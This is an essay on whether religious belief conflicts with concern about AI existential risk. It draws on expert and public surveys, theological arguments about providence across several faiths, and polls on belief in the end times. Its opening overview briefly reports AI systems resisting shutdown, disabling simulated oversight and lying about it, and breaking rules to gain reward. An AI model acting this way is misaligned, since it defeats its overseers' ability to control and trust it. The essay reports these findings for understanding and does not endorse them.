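# Religious belief, public attitudes to technological hazards, and concern about AI risk

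## What it would mean for AI concern and religious belief to conflict

AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe because humans lose control of it or misuse it. At its worst it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some writers hold that religious people cannot, or will not, take such a danger seriously. For instance, Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about extinction, argues that Christian belief long made human extinction close to unthinkable. Whether faith and concern about AI conflict depends a good deal on what "conflict" means and on what a concerned person believes.

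### How AI might cause a catastrophe, and how seriously experts take it

The usual account of AI risk is that a system may acquire goals its developers did not intend. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways for this to go wrong. The reward may not match what the developers want. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so nobody knows which one the system has learned. Gaining power and resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might resist control and harm people as a by-product, without malice or consciousness. Rivalry between the United States and China could make matters worse if the two countries skimp on safety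 for fear of losing, or go to war. Someone could also use an obedient system to design a biological weapon. Experts disagree about how close any of this is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but judged in February that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control. By October Rendall and colleagues were citing systems that had knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, though they still did not call any of their scenarios inevitable.

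*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how much harm 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, thought 24 AI risks might cause by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction. More than a million deaths would count, as would more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The average for AI with dangerous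 capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Even assuming practical, affordable safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a panel may worry more than other specialists do.

### Logical, statistical and institutional conflict

Two beliefs conflict logically when they cannot both be true. "God will never let human beings destroy themselves" conflicts in this way with "AI that humans build might destroy humanity." The doctrine of providence, which holds that God guides the course of the world, does not conflict with "AI might kill ten million people," and people have kept believing in it through wars and plagues that killed at least as many. Anyone who claims a logical conflict therefore has to name both the doctrine and the catastrophe, and argue from texts and definitions rather than polls.

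Two beliefs conflict statistically if people who hold one are less likely than everyone else to hold the other. If churchgoers worried less about AI, this would not settle whether that worry is logically compatible with their religion, because groups can also disagree about AI for reasons other than doctrine, such as party loyalty or schooling. People can also believe two things that cannot both be true. Even a proof that a creed rules out human extinction would not predict how its followers answer a pollster, since many of them may never have drawn that inference.

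Institutional conflict occurs when religious organisations or their leaders oppose action on AI risk or ignore it. What an organisation says may not reveal much about what its members believe. A denomination can publish a statement on AI that few of its members read, or it can stay silent because, for example, nobody on its staff follows the technology.

### Four judgments inside "concern about AI"

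Concern needs taking apart in the same way. Pollsters often let one question stand for four judgments:

- an AI catastrophe is possible;
- it is likely;
- humans would be its cause;
- it is worth acting against.

The wording of the question decides which of these a respondent is answering, for experts as much as for anyone. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 replies. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% who named malicious use, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues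 offer this as a corrective to the attention that speculative dangers receive. It is good evidence about what researchers put first, but it doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction impossible, or even very unlikely, because someone can put a 5% chance on disaster and still worry more about fraud.

The size of the imagined disaster also matters. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournaments in which forecasters estimated the probability of much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Those estimates, also for 2030, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

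Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about several of these judgments separately in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which covered extinction from any cause. In one American sample of 185 people, 92.4% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and the median estimate of extinction this century was 5%. In the same sample, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

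Coleman and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans to test whether people's priorities follow from how likely they think a risk is. They asked how probable extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. One group first answered the same question about the death of a city of a million people, which lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But the two groups hardly differed in their willingness to put extinction ahead of other issues. An argument may therefore persuade people that a risk meets their own threshold for top priority without changing their priorities.

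Older research used an even coarser measure. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) cites two studies in which a slight majority did not think humanity would go extinct. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible and someone who gives it a one in twenty chance could both give that answer.

What people think will cause the end of the world matters most when religion is involved. Many believers expect history to end in a final event, often one foretold in scripture. Researchers distinguish divine causation, the belief that God or another supernatural power will end the world, from human causation, the belief that human actions will.

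| Judgment | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|
| Is an AI catastrophe possible? | Yes. Somebody could use AI to make a plague that kills millions. |
| Is it likely? | No. She puts it at one in a hundred during her lifetime. |
| Would humans be the cause? | Of the plague, yes. Of the end of the world, no: God will bring that about. |
| Is it worth acting against? | Yes. One in a hundred is too high for her, and she thinks she owes her neighbours protection. |

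If a pollster asked Ruth whether AI will probably wipe out humanity, she would say no and be counted as a sceptic. If asked whether the world might end in her lifetime, she could well say yes and be counted as an alarmist. She would also say she supports strict laws for AI companies. All three answers are honest and consistent with one another. Her brother might instead expect humans to cause a disaster soon, but see no point in trying to stop what God has already decided to allow.

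### How researchers measure religiosity

Religiosity is how religious a person is. Researchers measure it by asking about affiliation (which religion, if any), attendance at services, strength of belief, or the importance of religion in the person's life. The answers can point to different levels of religiosity. For example, someone may identify as Catholic but never go to Mass, or pray every day without belonging to any religion.

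How a study measures religion can change its result. Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, studied perceptions of climate risk in 28 countries, meaning how likely and how severe people judge the hazard to be. People who regularly attended services generally saw less risk, whereas religious affiliation made only a limited difference that varied by country. Yet earlier international studies, several of which used questions about prayer or the importance of God, had found religious people *more* concerned about the climate. Saunders and colleagues think that beliefs about fate and the end of the world also matter to how people see climate change, but the survey had no questions on either, and attendance does not measure those beliefs.

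### What a correlation can and cannot show

If a survey found that churchgoers worry less about AI, age or politics might explain the difference, since churchgoers may be older than other people and, in the United States, may vote differently. Researchers can control for both by comparing people of similar age and politics to see whether the religious ones still differ. Saunders and colleagues describe an American study of climate concern that made this kind of comparison within one party. Among Democrats, affiliation with evangelical, Black Protestant or Catholic churches went with lower concern, while Jewish Democrats were more concerned than non-religious ones, so party alone could not account for the pattern. In other cases, controls reduce the difference. Countries with a Christian majority score higher on an index of environmental performance than countries where another religion predominates,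 but the majority religion explains little once researchers take national wealth and development into account.

Controls can also remove too much. If a church has shaped its members' politics, an analyst who holds politics constant leaves out the influence religion has through politics. The analyst cannot decide from statistics alone whether to control for politics, because the choice depends on whether they think the religion or the politics came first.

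A mediator is a variable on the proposed route from one thing to another. Religious people might fear AI because they have an aversion to playing God, a moral discomfort with humans taking over powers that they think belong to God or nature. The aversion would then be the mediator between religiosity and fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of religiosity goes with 0.5 points more aversion, and each point of aversion with 0.4 points more fear. The indirect effect, through aversion, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose that religiosity also calms people in some other way, perhaps through trust in providence, and that this direct effect is −0.2. Then:

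total effect = direct effect + indirect effect = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0

If religion increased fear of AI in some ways and reduced it in others, and these effects cancelled out, a pollster would find no link between religion and that fear. Surveys in which religion appears to make no difference therefore need careful interpretation.

None of these techniques can establish that a correlation is causal. Religion may change how people see AI, technology may change people's religiosity, or something else, such as education, may affect both. *AI and Religion* (Fenton and Shannahan, 2025) cites research that links rising automation with declining religiosity. Mediation analysis of a single survey does not solve the problem, because the analyst has to assume the direction of influence. Experiments do better because they assign treatments at random, but nobody can randomly assign people to be Muslims or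 atheists. Researchers can randomise only something much smaller, such as whether a participant reads a religious passage before answering, which may have little in common with a lifetime in a congregation.

### Whose views the evidence covers

Most research on religion and AI risk comes from the United States, and most of it concerns Christians. Even on climate change, Saunders and colleagues found that attempts to develop theory had focused mainly on Christianity. Fenton and Shannahan's British review covers Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim, Jewish and Sikh responses to AI as well as Christian ones. They also plan to interview at least 30 to 40 religious leaders, which should show how leaders think but cannot replace a survey of ordinary believers. The Delphi panel of experts was also geographically narrow, with 79% from Europe or North America.

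Self-selection is a separate problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, researchers asked the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk a version of the 2023 extinction question before the event. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are hardly typical. The same caution applies to a poll of one congregation or of one religious magazine's readers. Even a solid result for white American evangelicals may not hold for Catholics in Brazil or Muslims in Indonesia.

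## Whether religious doctrine rules out human-caused extinction

The likeliest place to find a logical conflict between religious belief and fear of human extinction is an argument about providence. In its Christian form it runs:

1. God governs history.
2. God has promised that humanity will last until a final judgment.
3. So human beings cannot bring about their own extinction before then.
4. So nobody needs to work on preventing it.

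Line 3 is about what can happen, and line 4 is about what people should do, so a believer could accept line 3 and still reject line 4.

### Immortal souls and the end of the species

Torres (2017), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave a shorter argument for line 3. Christianity and Islam both teach that every person has an immortal soul and that God will raise the dead. On the usual interpretation, people then spend eternity in either heaven or hell. Human beings would therefore always exist somewhere, so Torres concludes that neither religion can allow for human extinction.

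Belief in an afterlife doesn't rule out human extinction in the sense that concerns people who worry about AI, which is that nobody is left alive on Earth. It rules out only the end of all human souls. Christians who believe that a driver's soul survives a crash still say that the driver died. In the same way, every human soul could be in heaven or hell after the last person on Earth had died, though an afterlife might make extinction less terrible.

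Torres also separates three ways in which religion might weaken concern:

- Believers may ignore a looming catastrophe because God is in control or, at the extreme, welcome it.
- They may think extinction impossible and therefore not worth worrying about.
- They may reject the goal of a "posthuman" civilisation, in which technology has greatly extended people's lives and mental powers. Some philosophers count a permanent failure to reach that condition as an existential catastrophe.

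Rejecting a posthuman future has little to do with whether AI might kill everyone. Someone who thinks God made human nature as it should be won't regret losing that future, and may have an extra reason to distrust companies that want to build it. Ignoring or welcoming disaster is an attitude, and people can hold it while believing that disaster is possible. Only the belief that extinction is impossible could logically conflict with the claim that AI might kill everyone, which is why lines 2 and 3 matter so much.

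### What a governing God might allow

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that belief in providence does not excuse Christians from guarding against human extinction. Some people infer that because God is in charge, there is nothing to do. Riedener considers this inference within the theology of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose work still shapes Catholic thought. Aquinas's God knows everything, can do anything that involves no contradiction, and loves everything that exists, so he might seem unlikely to let humanity die out. Riedener compares the case to road safety. Christians may believe that any accident accords with God's will, and may take comfort from this, yet they ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. He adds that if all the misery so far is compatible with providence, extinction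 might be too.

Wohlever Sánchez makes a similar reply in *Christianity & Existential Risk*, written for the network Effective Altruism for Christians. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good.) Wohlever Sánchez argues that if God's control made it pointless to prevent extinction, it would also be pointless to relieve poverty, but the Bible plainly tells Christians to help the poor. Wohlever Sánchez thinks the case for prevention depends on free will, and that believers who think humans have at least some freedom have reason to listen to the experts.

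These replies are convincing against line 1 on its own. They are weaker against line 2, because many Christians think God has made a promise about the human species, whereas he has not promised anyone a safe drive home.

Scholars also disagree about how much caution faith calls for. Roser, in *Control or surrender*, sees a tension between effective altruism, which encourages people to take control, and Christianity, which encourages surrender to God. Riedener doubts that partial surrender makes sense. He finds the view unstable if it means that Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists, and he thinks God's existence would call for either full caution or none. He may be overlooking a middle position, since people who are trusting often take ordinary precautions but skip extraordinary ones. It is not obvious which kind a pause in AI development would be.

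### What God has promised

The promise people cite most readily comes after the flood, when God tells Noah that a flood will never again destroy all life (Genesis 9:11). It covers only floods, and it limits what God will do, not what humans might do to themselves.

The New Testament offers better evidence for line 2. In 2022 the Catholic priest Peter Wygnanski posted an essay, *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, on an effective altruist forum, and a reader who was raised Catholic but had left the Church replied with three texts. According to the creeds, Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. Paul writes that believers who are still alive on that day will rise to meet him. Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. The reader inferred that there must be living people and a church when Christ returns, so humanity cannot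 die out first.

Riedener thinks the Bible contains many more visions of a grim end than promises of a long future, and that some of these visions involve human violence. His example is Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle shortly before earth and heaven vanish. It is a poor example, because between those events God ends the war by sending fire from heaven to consume the attacking armies.

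So a Christian who takes these prophecies at face value has grounds for line 2. But the texts imply only that somebody will be alive at the end, which could mean ten billion people or ten thousand.

### Whether humanity can fail

Wygnanski disputes line 3. He argues that before 1945 no generation could do much to shorten humanity's future, so trust was the right attitude towards it. Nuclear weapons changed this, and engineered pandemics and AI add to the danger. In his view, believers must now trust in providence while recognising that human choices could destroy the future, much as they trust God with their own lives and still look after their health. He finds a precedent in Luke's gospel, where Jesus first sends his disciples out with no bag, bread or money, but later, when their mission has become harder, tells them to take a purse and a bag.

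Wygnanski's main argument, which draws on the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and his collaborators, is that God has not fixed the date of the end and that it depends partly on what people do. Many early Christian theologians thought that prayer and repentance could delay or hasten the end. Justin Martyr wrote that God was holding off the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians, and Tertullian prayed for the end to come later. Wygnanski then draws an analogy with individuals, who can fail to live out the purpose for which God made them. If humanity also has a part to play in God's plan, perhaps it too can fail, and extinction would then be the work of humans, not God. He rejects the idea that Christ would be sure to return just in time, because this would turn the end of history into a safety net for human mistakes.

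The argument is weakest where it moves from the end being delayed to the end never happening. A teacher who postpones an exam until the class is ready has not made it possible for the exam never to take place. Tertullian wanted more time before the end, but nothing suggests he thought humans could pre-empt it. Wygnanski knows his proposal is new, since he notes that Aquinas considered a universe without humans an impossible supposition. He appeals to John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal who argued that doctrine can develop as long as its principles stay the same. Wygnanski's critic on the forum objected that Christ's return to a living humanity is itself one of those principles.

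Another reader tried to resolve the dispute by arguing that prophecies come true through what people do. By analogy, the reader had been certain of finishing the forum comment but still had to type it. The former Catholic objected that the analogy leaves God out. Christians believe that God acts in the world at every moment, not just at its creation. If everyone died before Christ's return, God would have broken his word, so something would have to be different about God and not only about human beings.

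Wygnanski replied that theologians have long had to reconcile providence with the fact that individuals can go astray, and that he was optimistic about doing the same for the species. The critic had a good answer. Christians accept that individuals can be lost because Jesus teaches it, for example in his parables. No text teaches that humanity might die out before the judgment, and several seem to imply the opposite. Wygnanski would therefore have to explain how something in scripture could turn out false, whereas theologians who write about lost individuals are explaining how something in scripture can be true.

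The critic has the stronger argument on the passages they discussed. Wygnanski's position could still be defended by reading the promise as conditional, and the Bible offers some support for that reading. In Jeremiah 18, God declares that if he promises to build up a nation and it then does evil, he may withdraw the good he intended. Any disagreement among Christians would have to be about whether this applies to Christ's return, which the creeds state without conditions. Wygnanski (2024) did not claim to have settled that question in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*. He wrote that the power to cause extinction raises "new and thorny questions" about providence, then turned to why anyone should make sacrifices for people who do not yet exist.

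Wygnanski's answer draws on Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. Ratzinger compared hope for a perfect future society to the fruit that hung just out of Tantalus's reach, because the people who make sacrifices for it never live to see it. Eternity, by contrast, can enter the present. Christians who hope for God's kingdom already belong to one body with everyone who will ever live, so Wygnanski thinks they are bound to future generations by love. This could motivate believers who already accept that the future is at risk, but not those who think God has guaranteed it.

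### Whether the promise makes prevention needless

Even if line 3 is true, line 4 doesn't follow, because God might keep the promise through human effort. The book *All the Lives You Can Change*, an introduction to effective altruism for Christians, takes this view and points out that God in the Bible often carries out his plans through human actions, from Mary's obedience to Judas's treachery. A closer parallel is the shipwreck in Acts 27, where Paul sees no contradiction between a guaranteed outcome and the need for urgent action. An angel assures him that everyone aboard will live. Yet when the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose.

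In *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of the book, the blogger Ozy Brennan objects that this kind of reply "saves existential risk work at the cost of effective altruism itself." Effective altruists choose between causes by comparing what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. If God will certainly prevent extinction either way, the work makes no difference. Brennan argues that someone who does it anyway, in case God is using them, could use the same reasoning to justify any job, including one that plenty of other people would have done.

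That is a serious problem for a Christian who wants to rank causes by their effects, but less of one for a Christian who thinks in terms of duties, as Paul's soldiers presumably did. Brennan also suggests a way the work could still make a difference. God might have to let civilisation collapse because nothing else would stop a pandemic that was about to kill everyone. People who prevented the pandemic would then have prevented the collapse, even though humanity would have survived either way.

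Wells, in *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, tells readers that the world will end by God's command and not through AI, so they need not fear an accidental apocalypse. He still wants safeguards built into AI systems, because the people who make and use them are sinful. He seems to consider human misuse of AI a greater danger than a system acting on its own. A reader who followed his advice might therefore support laws against AI-made weapons but see less need for research on keeping control of a superintelligence.

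Believers could be certain how the world will end without knowing when. *Christians should be longtermists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares careless Christians to someone playing a video game with a limited number of turns. Spending all your gold on the last turn makes sense, but only because a counter shows that the game is about to finish. The post points out that Jesus gave his followers no such counter, so they should not use up the world's resources as if they had one.

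### A believer who expects survivors

Ruth, the imagined believer who expects God and not humans to end the world, can show how much of the usual case for prevention survives her doctrine. Suppose she is certain that at least a million people will be alive at the last judgment. About 8 billion are alive today. Her atheist neighbour worries about a plague, designed with the help of AI, that would kill everyone. Ruth thinks the same plague would leave a million survivors. If each of them puts the chance of it at 1%, the expected number of deaths is:

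- neighbour: 1% × 8,000 million = 80 million
- Ruth: 1% × 7,999 million = 79.99 million

As far as people now living are concerned, their reasons for wanting to stop the plague are practically identical.

Ruth and the neighbour differ over the people who might live later. Riedener describes a future in which 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, over another billion years, which comes to 100 million billion (10¹⁷) lives. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10⁹, or a billion lives. The neighbour may find this a reason to put extinction above every other cause. Ruth will not, because she thinks that humans cannot cut the future short and she has no idea whether God means it to last a billion years. Her doctrine removes these future lives from the argument, and with them much of the case for caring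 more about extinction than about a disaster that kills 99% of people.

Ruth could reject the first calculation only if she believed that God has promised to prevent mass death as well as extinction. She would then have to explain why God allowed the Black Death.

### Extinction as sin

A Christian who is unsure about line 3 might also ask how bad it would be if humans destroyed themselves. Riedener offers three answers from Aquinas, none of which depends on adding up future lives.

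The first comes from natural law, the idea that people can learn what God wants of them from the inclinations he has given them. Aquinas lists self-preservation, having and raising children, and seeking the truth about God. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity went extinct, the entire species would permanently fail to fulfil every part of its purpose.

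Aquinas considered pride the gravest of sins. It consists in aiming above one's place, especially by taking over powers that belong to God, such as the power over life and death. If a technology such as AI escaped human control and killed everyone, people would have overestimated their mastery of it and made a life-and-death decision for all of humanity.

The last answer rests on humanity's place in creation. For Aquinas, humans are the only physical creatures who can know God and so the only ones made in his image. Riedener argues that, for Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from a world containing one contented lizard, because a universe without humans would have lost its most valuable part. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by their total welfare, sees only a difference of degree between the two worlds.

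Riedener also rejects the excuse that nobody would have intended human extinction. Aquinas allowed people to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence, but only if the good is in proportion to the harm and there is no safer way to achieve it. He also held that a person who kills by accident, without having taken due care, shares in the guilt of homicide. Aquinas had no concept of expected value, so Riedener updates his view by arguing that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they hit somebody below only 5% of the time.

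Riedener's conclusion is stricter than the utilitarian one in one respect. A utilitarian weighs reducing the risk of extinction against helping the poor, whereas Riedener treats not destroying humanity as a duty like not killing, which nobody can fulfil by giving generously to famine relief instead. But Thomists may not lie, steal or kill to fulfil this duty.

Riedener's argument has two limits that matter for AI. First, it concerns what humanity owes collectively and sets aside what any individual ought to do. A duty not to cause extinction falls most obviously on the people building dangerous systems. It is less clear what it requires of an ordinary believer who causes no such risk and has limited resources to give. Second, the argument covers only extinction that happens before a non-human intelligence has taken humanity's place, which excludes a superintelligence that killed everyone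 and carried on without them. Riedener leaves open whether humans who turned themselves into AI would have missed their purpose or fulfilled it. Most Christians would presumably find it easier to judge a case in which AI systems murdered their makers, since that would be hard to see as perfecting God's image.

### Bad futures that leave people alive

Even if one accepts the whole argument from providence, including line 4, it applies only to extinction. Brennan thinks that Christians who want to improve the long-term future should focus less on whether there will be one and more on what it will be like. For AI this would mean working on value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it, and on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their economies and governments as AI takes over more of the work. Either could last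 long enough to count as an existential catastrophe without anyone dying. Line 2 doesn't rule out either outcome, because a promise that humans will exist doesn't guarantee that they will be free, and in Revelation 13 a tyrant rules every nation before the end.

Brennan gives two further reasons for Christians to see AI differently. First, to an atheist, extinction might destroy everything of value, whereas Christians expect the end of the present world to begin a far better one. This difference is real, but it applies to God's ending of the world and not obviously to an ending that humans brought about against his will. Second, Christians believe in objective morality, which should make it easier to give an AI good goals, because the right goals are a fact about the universe and not an arbitrary point among many similar ones. This reason is weak. Even if there is a correct answer, developers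 would still have to find out whether a system had learned it, and the system might not act on it, just as people who know the Ten Commandments often break them.

Christians in the effective altruism movement have not settled these questions. In June 2024, the network Effective Altruism for Christians published a research agenda that still listed the question of whether Christians need to care about future people at all (EACH, 2024).

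### Jewish and Islamic texts

Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer knew of only a handful of academic articles on effective altruism and faith when they put together *Effective Altruism and Religion*, the first book on the subject. For Judaism, Islam and Hinduism, the classical texts remain the best guide to whether doctrine rules out human-caused extinction.

Jewish sources disagree about how long the world will last. In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 97a), Rav Katina teaches that it will exist for six thousand years and then lie in ruins for a thousand. By the traditional calendar, the six thousand years end in 2240. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher, dismissed this in his *Guide of the Perplexed* as one man's opinion and held that God would preserve the world forever. Neither view gives humans a role in ending the world. But in *Ecclesiastes Rabbah*, a well-known rabbinic commentary,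 God leads Adam around the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it. The warning implies that humans can do lasting damage.

The Talmud also contains a debate much like the one between Wygnanski and his critic. Rabbi Eliezer says that Israel will be redeemed only if it repents. Rabbi Joshua replies that if Israel does not repent on its own, God will send a king as cruel as Haman, the villain of the Book of Esther, to make it repent. On Joshua's view, redemption is certain, but human failure determines how much suffering comes before it.

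On line 4, the Talmud tells people not to stand in a dangerous place and expect a miracle (Shabbat 32a). An Orthodox Jew would probably treat AI safety as a question about what Jewish law, or halakhah, requires. David Manheim's chapter in the same book is about charity, not extinction, but it suggests how evidence might be used to answer such a question. As Roser and colleagues summarise it, he thinks the findings of effective altruists can inform halakhah without guiding or changing it.

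Islamic texts give Torres some support, though not because of immortal souls. According to the Qur'an (7:187), only God knows when the Hour, the end of the world, will come. In *Sahih Muslim*, one of the most authoritative collections of Muhammad's sayings, he teaches that the Hour will come upon the worst of people, which implies that people will still exist then. But the Qur'an also says that God does not need the human race and could, if he willed, remove it and bring a new creation in its place (35:16). Many Sunni theologians, following al-Ash'ari, add that God creates every human act, for which the person is still responsible. On that view, a disaster with AI could be both God's doing and an engineer's fault, so divine and human causation would not exclude each other.

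Muslim teaching gives little support to line 4. In a saying that al-Tirmidhi collected, a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. In another, anyone holding a palm shoot when the Hour arrives should plant it if they can. The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali wrote that a hungry man who will not reach for the food in front of him because he trusts God to feed him is mad, not pious. These teachings do not show that Muslims worry about catastrophe. Torres cites a 2014 British study in which Muslims felt a duty to care for the environment but saw little urgency about climate change, partly because they trusted in God.

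### Cycles of destruction in Hindu and Buddhist texts

Line 2 has no obvious equivalent in religions without a final judgment. Hindu texts describe time as a repeating series of ages. The *Vishnu Purana* places the present in the Kali age, the last and worst of four. Tradition holds that this age began in 3102 BCE and will last 432,000 years, so about 427,000 remain. As it ends, Vishnu will appear as Kalki, destroy the wicked, and restore virtue among the survivors, from whom a new humanity will descend. The *Bhagavad Gita* describes a much longer cycle, in which all beings dissolve when the creator god Brahma's night begins and emerge again at his dawn. Each of his days lasts 4.32 billion years.

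A Hindu who took these figures literally would have reason to think that AI could not wipe out humanity this century. The texts still allow for horrors in the meantime, and Hinduism has no central authority to require a literal reading. A fixed timetable also does not excuse inaction. In the *Gita*, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that he, Krishna, has already killed the enemy, but that Arjuna must still fight as his instrument. *All the Lives You Can Change* makes a similar reply on behalf of Christians.

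An early Buddhist discourse, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, comes closest of these texts to describing human-caused near-extinction. Poverty leads to theft and theft to killing, until people live for only ten years. For seven days they mistake one another for wild animals and kill each other with swords. A few hide in forests and caves, then come out, embrace, and resolve to stop killing. A long recovery follows, ending with the coming of the next Buddha. Humans cause all of the violence and decide to stop it themselves. Although some people survive, the story gives little reason for calm.

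Rebirth raises a different question, whether saving humanity is worthwhile. Baker's *Buddhism and effective altruism* argues that on the classical Indian Buddhist view, efforts to safeguard humanity's long-term future are futile. On this view, everyone who has not reached enlightenment will be reborn into a life full of suffering whether or not those efforts succeed, so the only lasting help is to free beings from the cycle of rebirth. The full chapter adds that spending even on mosquito nets is a relative waste of money if Buddhism is true, as spending on monasteries is if it is false.

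The same chapter also provides grounds for a Buddhist to oppose human extinction. Humans matter more than other animals in much Buddhist thought because only they can reach awakening in their present life. Baker also accepts that Buddhists might help others towards awakening indirectly, by maintaining a monastery or trying to change the direction of society. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the monasteries, their teachers and everyone who could learn from them, and on the traditional view it could be an extremely long time before humans existed again. The rule against killing, which binds both monks and committed lay Buddhists, would also forbid causing such a catastrophe. A classical Buddhist could therefore agree that humans must not destroy themselves, but still think that most of what effective altruists hope to save is not worth having.

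## How belief in divine control and the end times affects support for prevention

Most religious people have never worked through an argument about providence, and a believer whose church teaches a duty to guard against disaster may still feel there is little point in trying. Surveys are the best way to find out how common that feeling is, although people who tell a pollster that the world will end can mean very different things.

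### How belief could weaken support

People who expect God to end the world might do less to prevent a catastrophe for at least four reasons:

- Futility: God will end the world whatever humans do, so prevention is wasted effort.
- A short horizon: the world will end soon, so nobody will be left to enjoy the benefits of prevention.
- Impiety: the disaster belongs to God's plan, so resisting it looks like rebellion.
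- Welcome: something better will follow the end, so there is no reason to stop it.

A hypothetical example shows how expecting the world to end soon could reduce support for prevention. Suppose a climate policy costs a household $100 today and will spare its descendants $400 of damage in 50 years. Anyone who is sure the world will still exist then should think this a bargain. But a believer who sees an 80% chance that Christ will return first expects a benefit of only 20% × $400 = $80, which is less than the policy costs.

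The same belief weakens the case for preventing a nearer danger much less. If the chance of Christ's return is the same every year, an 80% chance over 50 years means a chance of about 15% over five. Suppose the $100 would prevent $400 of damage from an AI disaster five years away. The believer would expect a benefit of 85% × $400 = $340. Expecting Christ's return is therefore a weaker reason to ignore an AI system that may exist in 2030 than to ignore the sea level in 2100.

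Whether believers see prevention as futile depends on how much they think humans can influence what God does, not on when they expect the end. Traditions differ on how much influence humans have. In *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, an interview in the magazine Nautilus, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele suggests that Calvinists may think nothing can be done about the end, because they believe in predestination, the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Catholic and Orthodox Christians have more often thought that a just king or a reform movement could delay the end. Gabriele offers this only as a first thought, and Calvinists' reputation for hard work and strict government counts against it.

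Belief that the end times are near could also increase support for prevention, because people who watch the news for signs of the end may take wars, plagues and new technologies more seriously than other people do.

### How many Americans expect the end soon

Estimates of how many Americans expect the end soon range from 14% to 41%, depending on the question. The lowest comes from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a poll of 1,101 adult citizens named for the moment when many evangelicals believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. The highest comes from a 2010 Pew Research Center poll that Torres cites. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) reports two figures in between, one from its own survey and one from Pew.

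| Survey | Belief | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | The end foretold in Revelation will happen in my lifetime | 14% |
| Neiheisel and Djupe, 2023 | We are entering the prophesied End Times | 29% |
| Pew, 2022 | We are living in the end times | 39% |
| Pew, 2010 | Jesus will definitely or probably return by 2050 | 41% |

People who believe that these are the end times do not necessarily expect to see the end, and a short time horizon can hardly explain the views of those who don't. In Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, 63% of evangelicals said that humanity was living in the end times, according to ChurchLeaders' *39% of Americans Believe the World Is Ending*. But Pew also found that half of evangelicals were unsure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, and another 21% thought he would not.

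J. D. Vance, the US vice president, is just as vague about dates. In 2026 he told a podcaster that the end times might be a few months or thousands of years away, and that there was a lot of work to do now. Neiheisel and Djupe see this as part of a wider trend, arguing that since the late 1970s the public has largely stopped caring about distinctions such as whether Christ will return before a thousand-year reign of peace (premillennialism) or after it (postmillennialism). Instead, they argue, people have settled into a general sense that the end may be near. They have found that this outlook is associated with hoarding guns and preparing for disaster. People who do this are not passive, but they are preparing to survive a catastrophe, which does little to prevent one.

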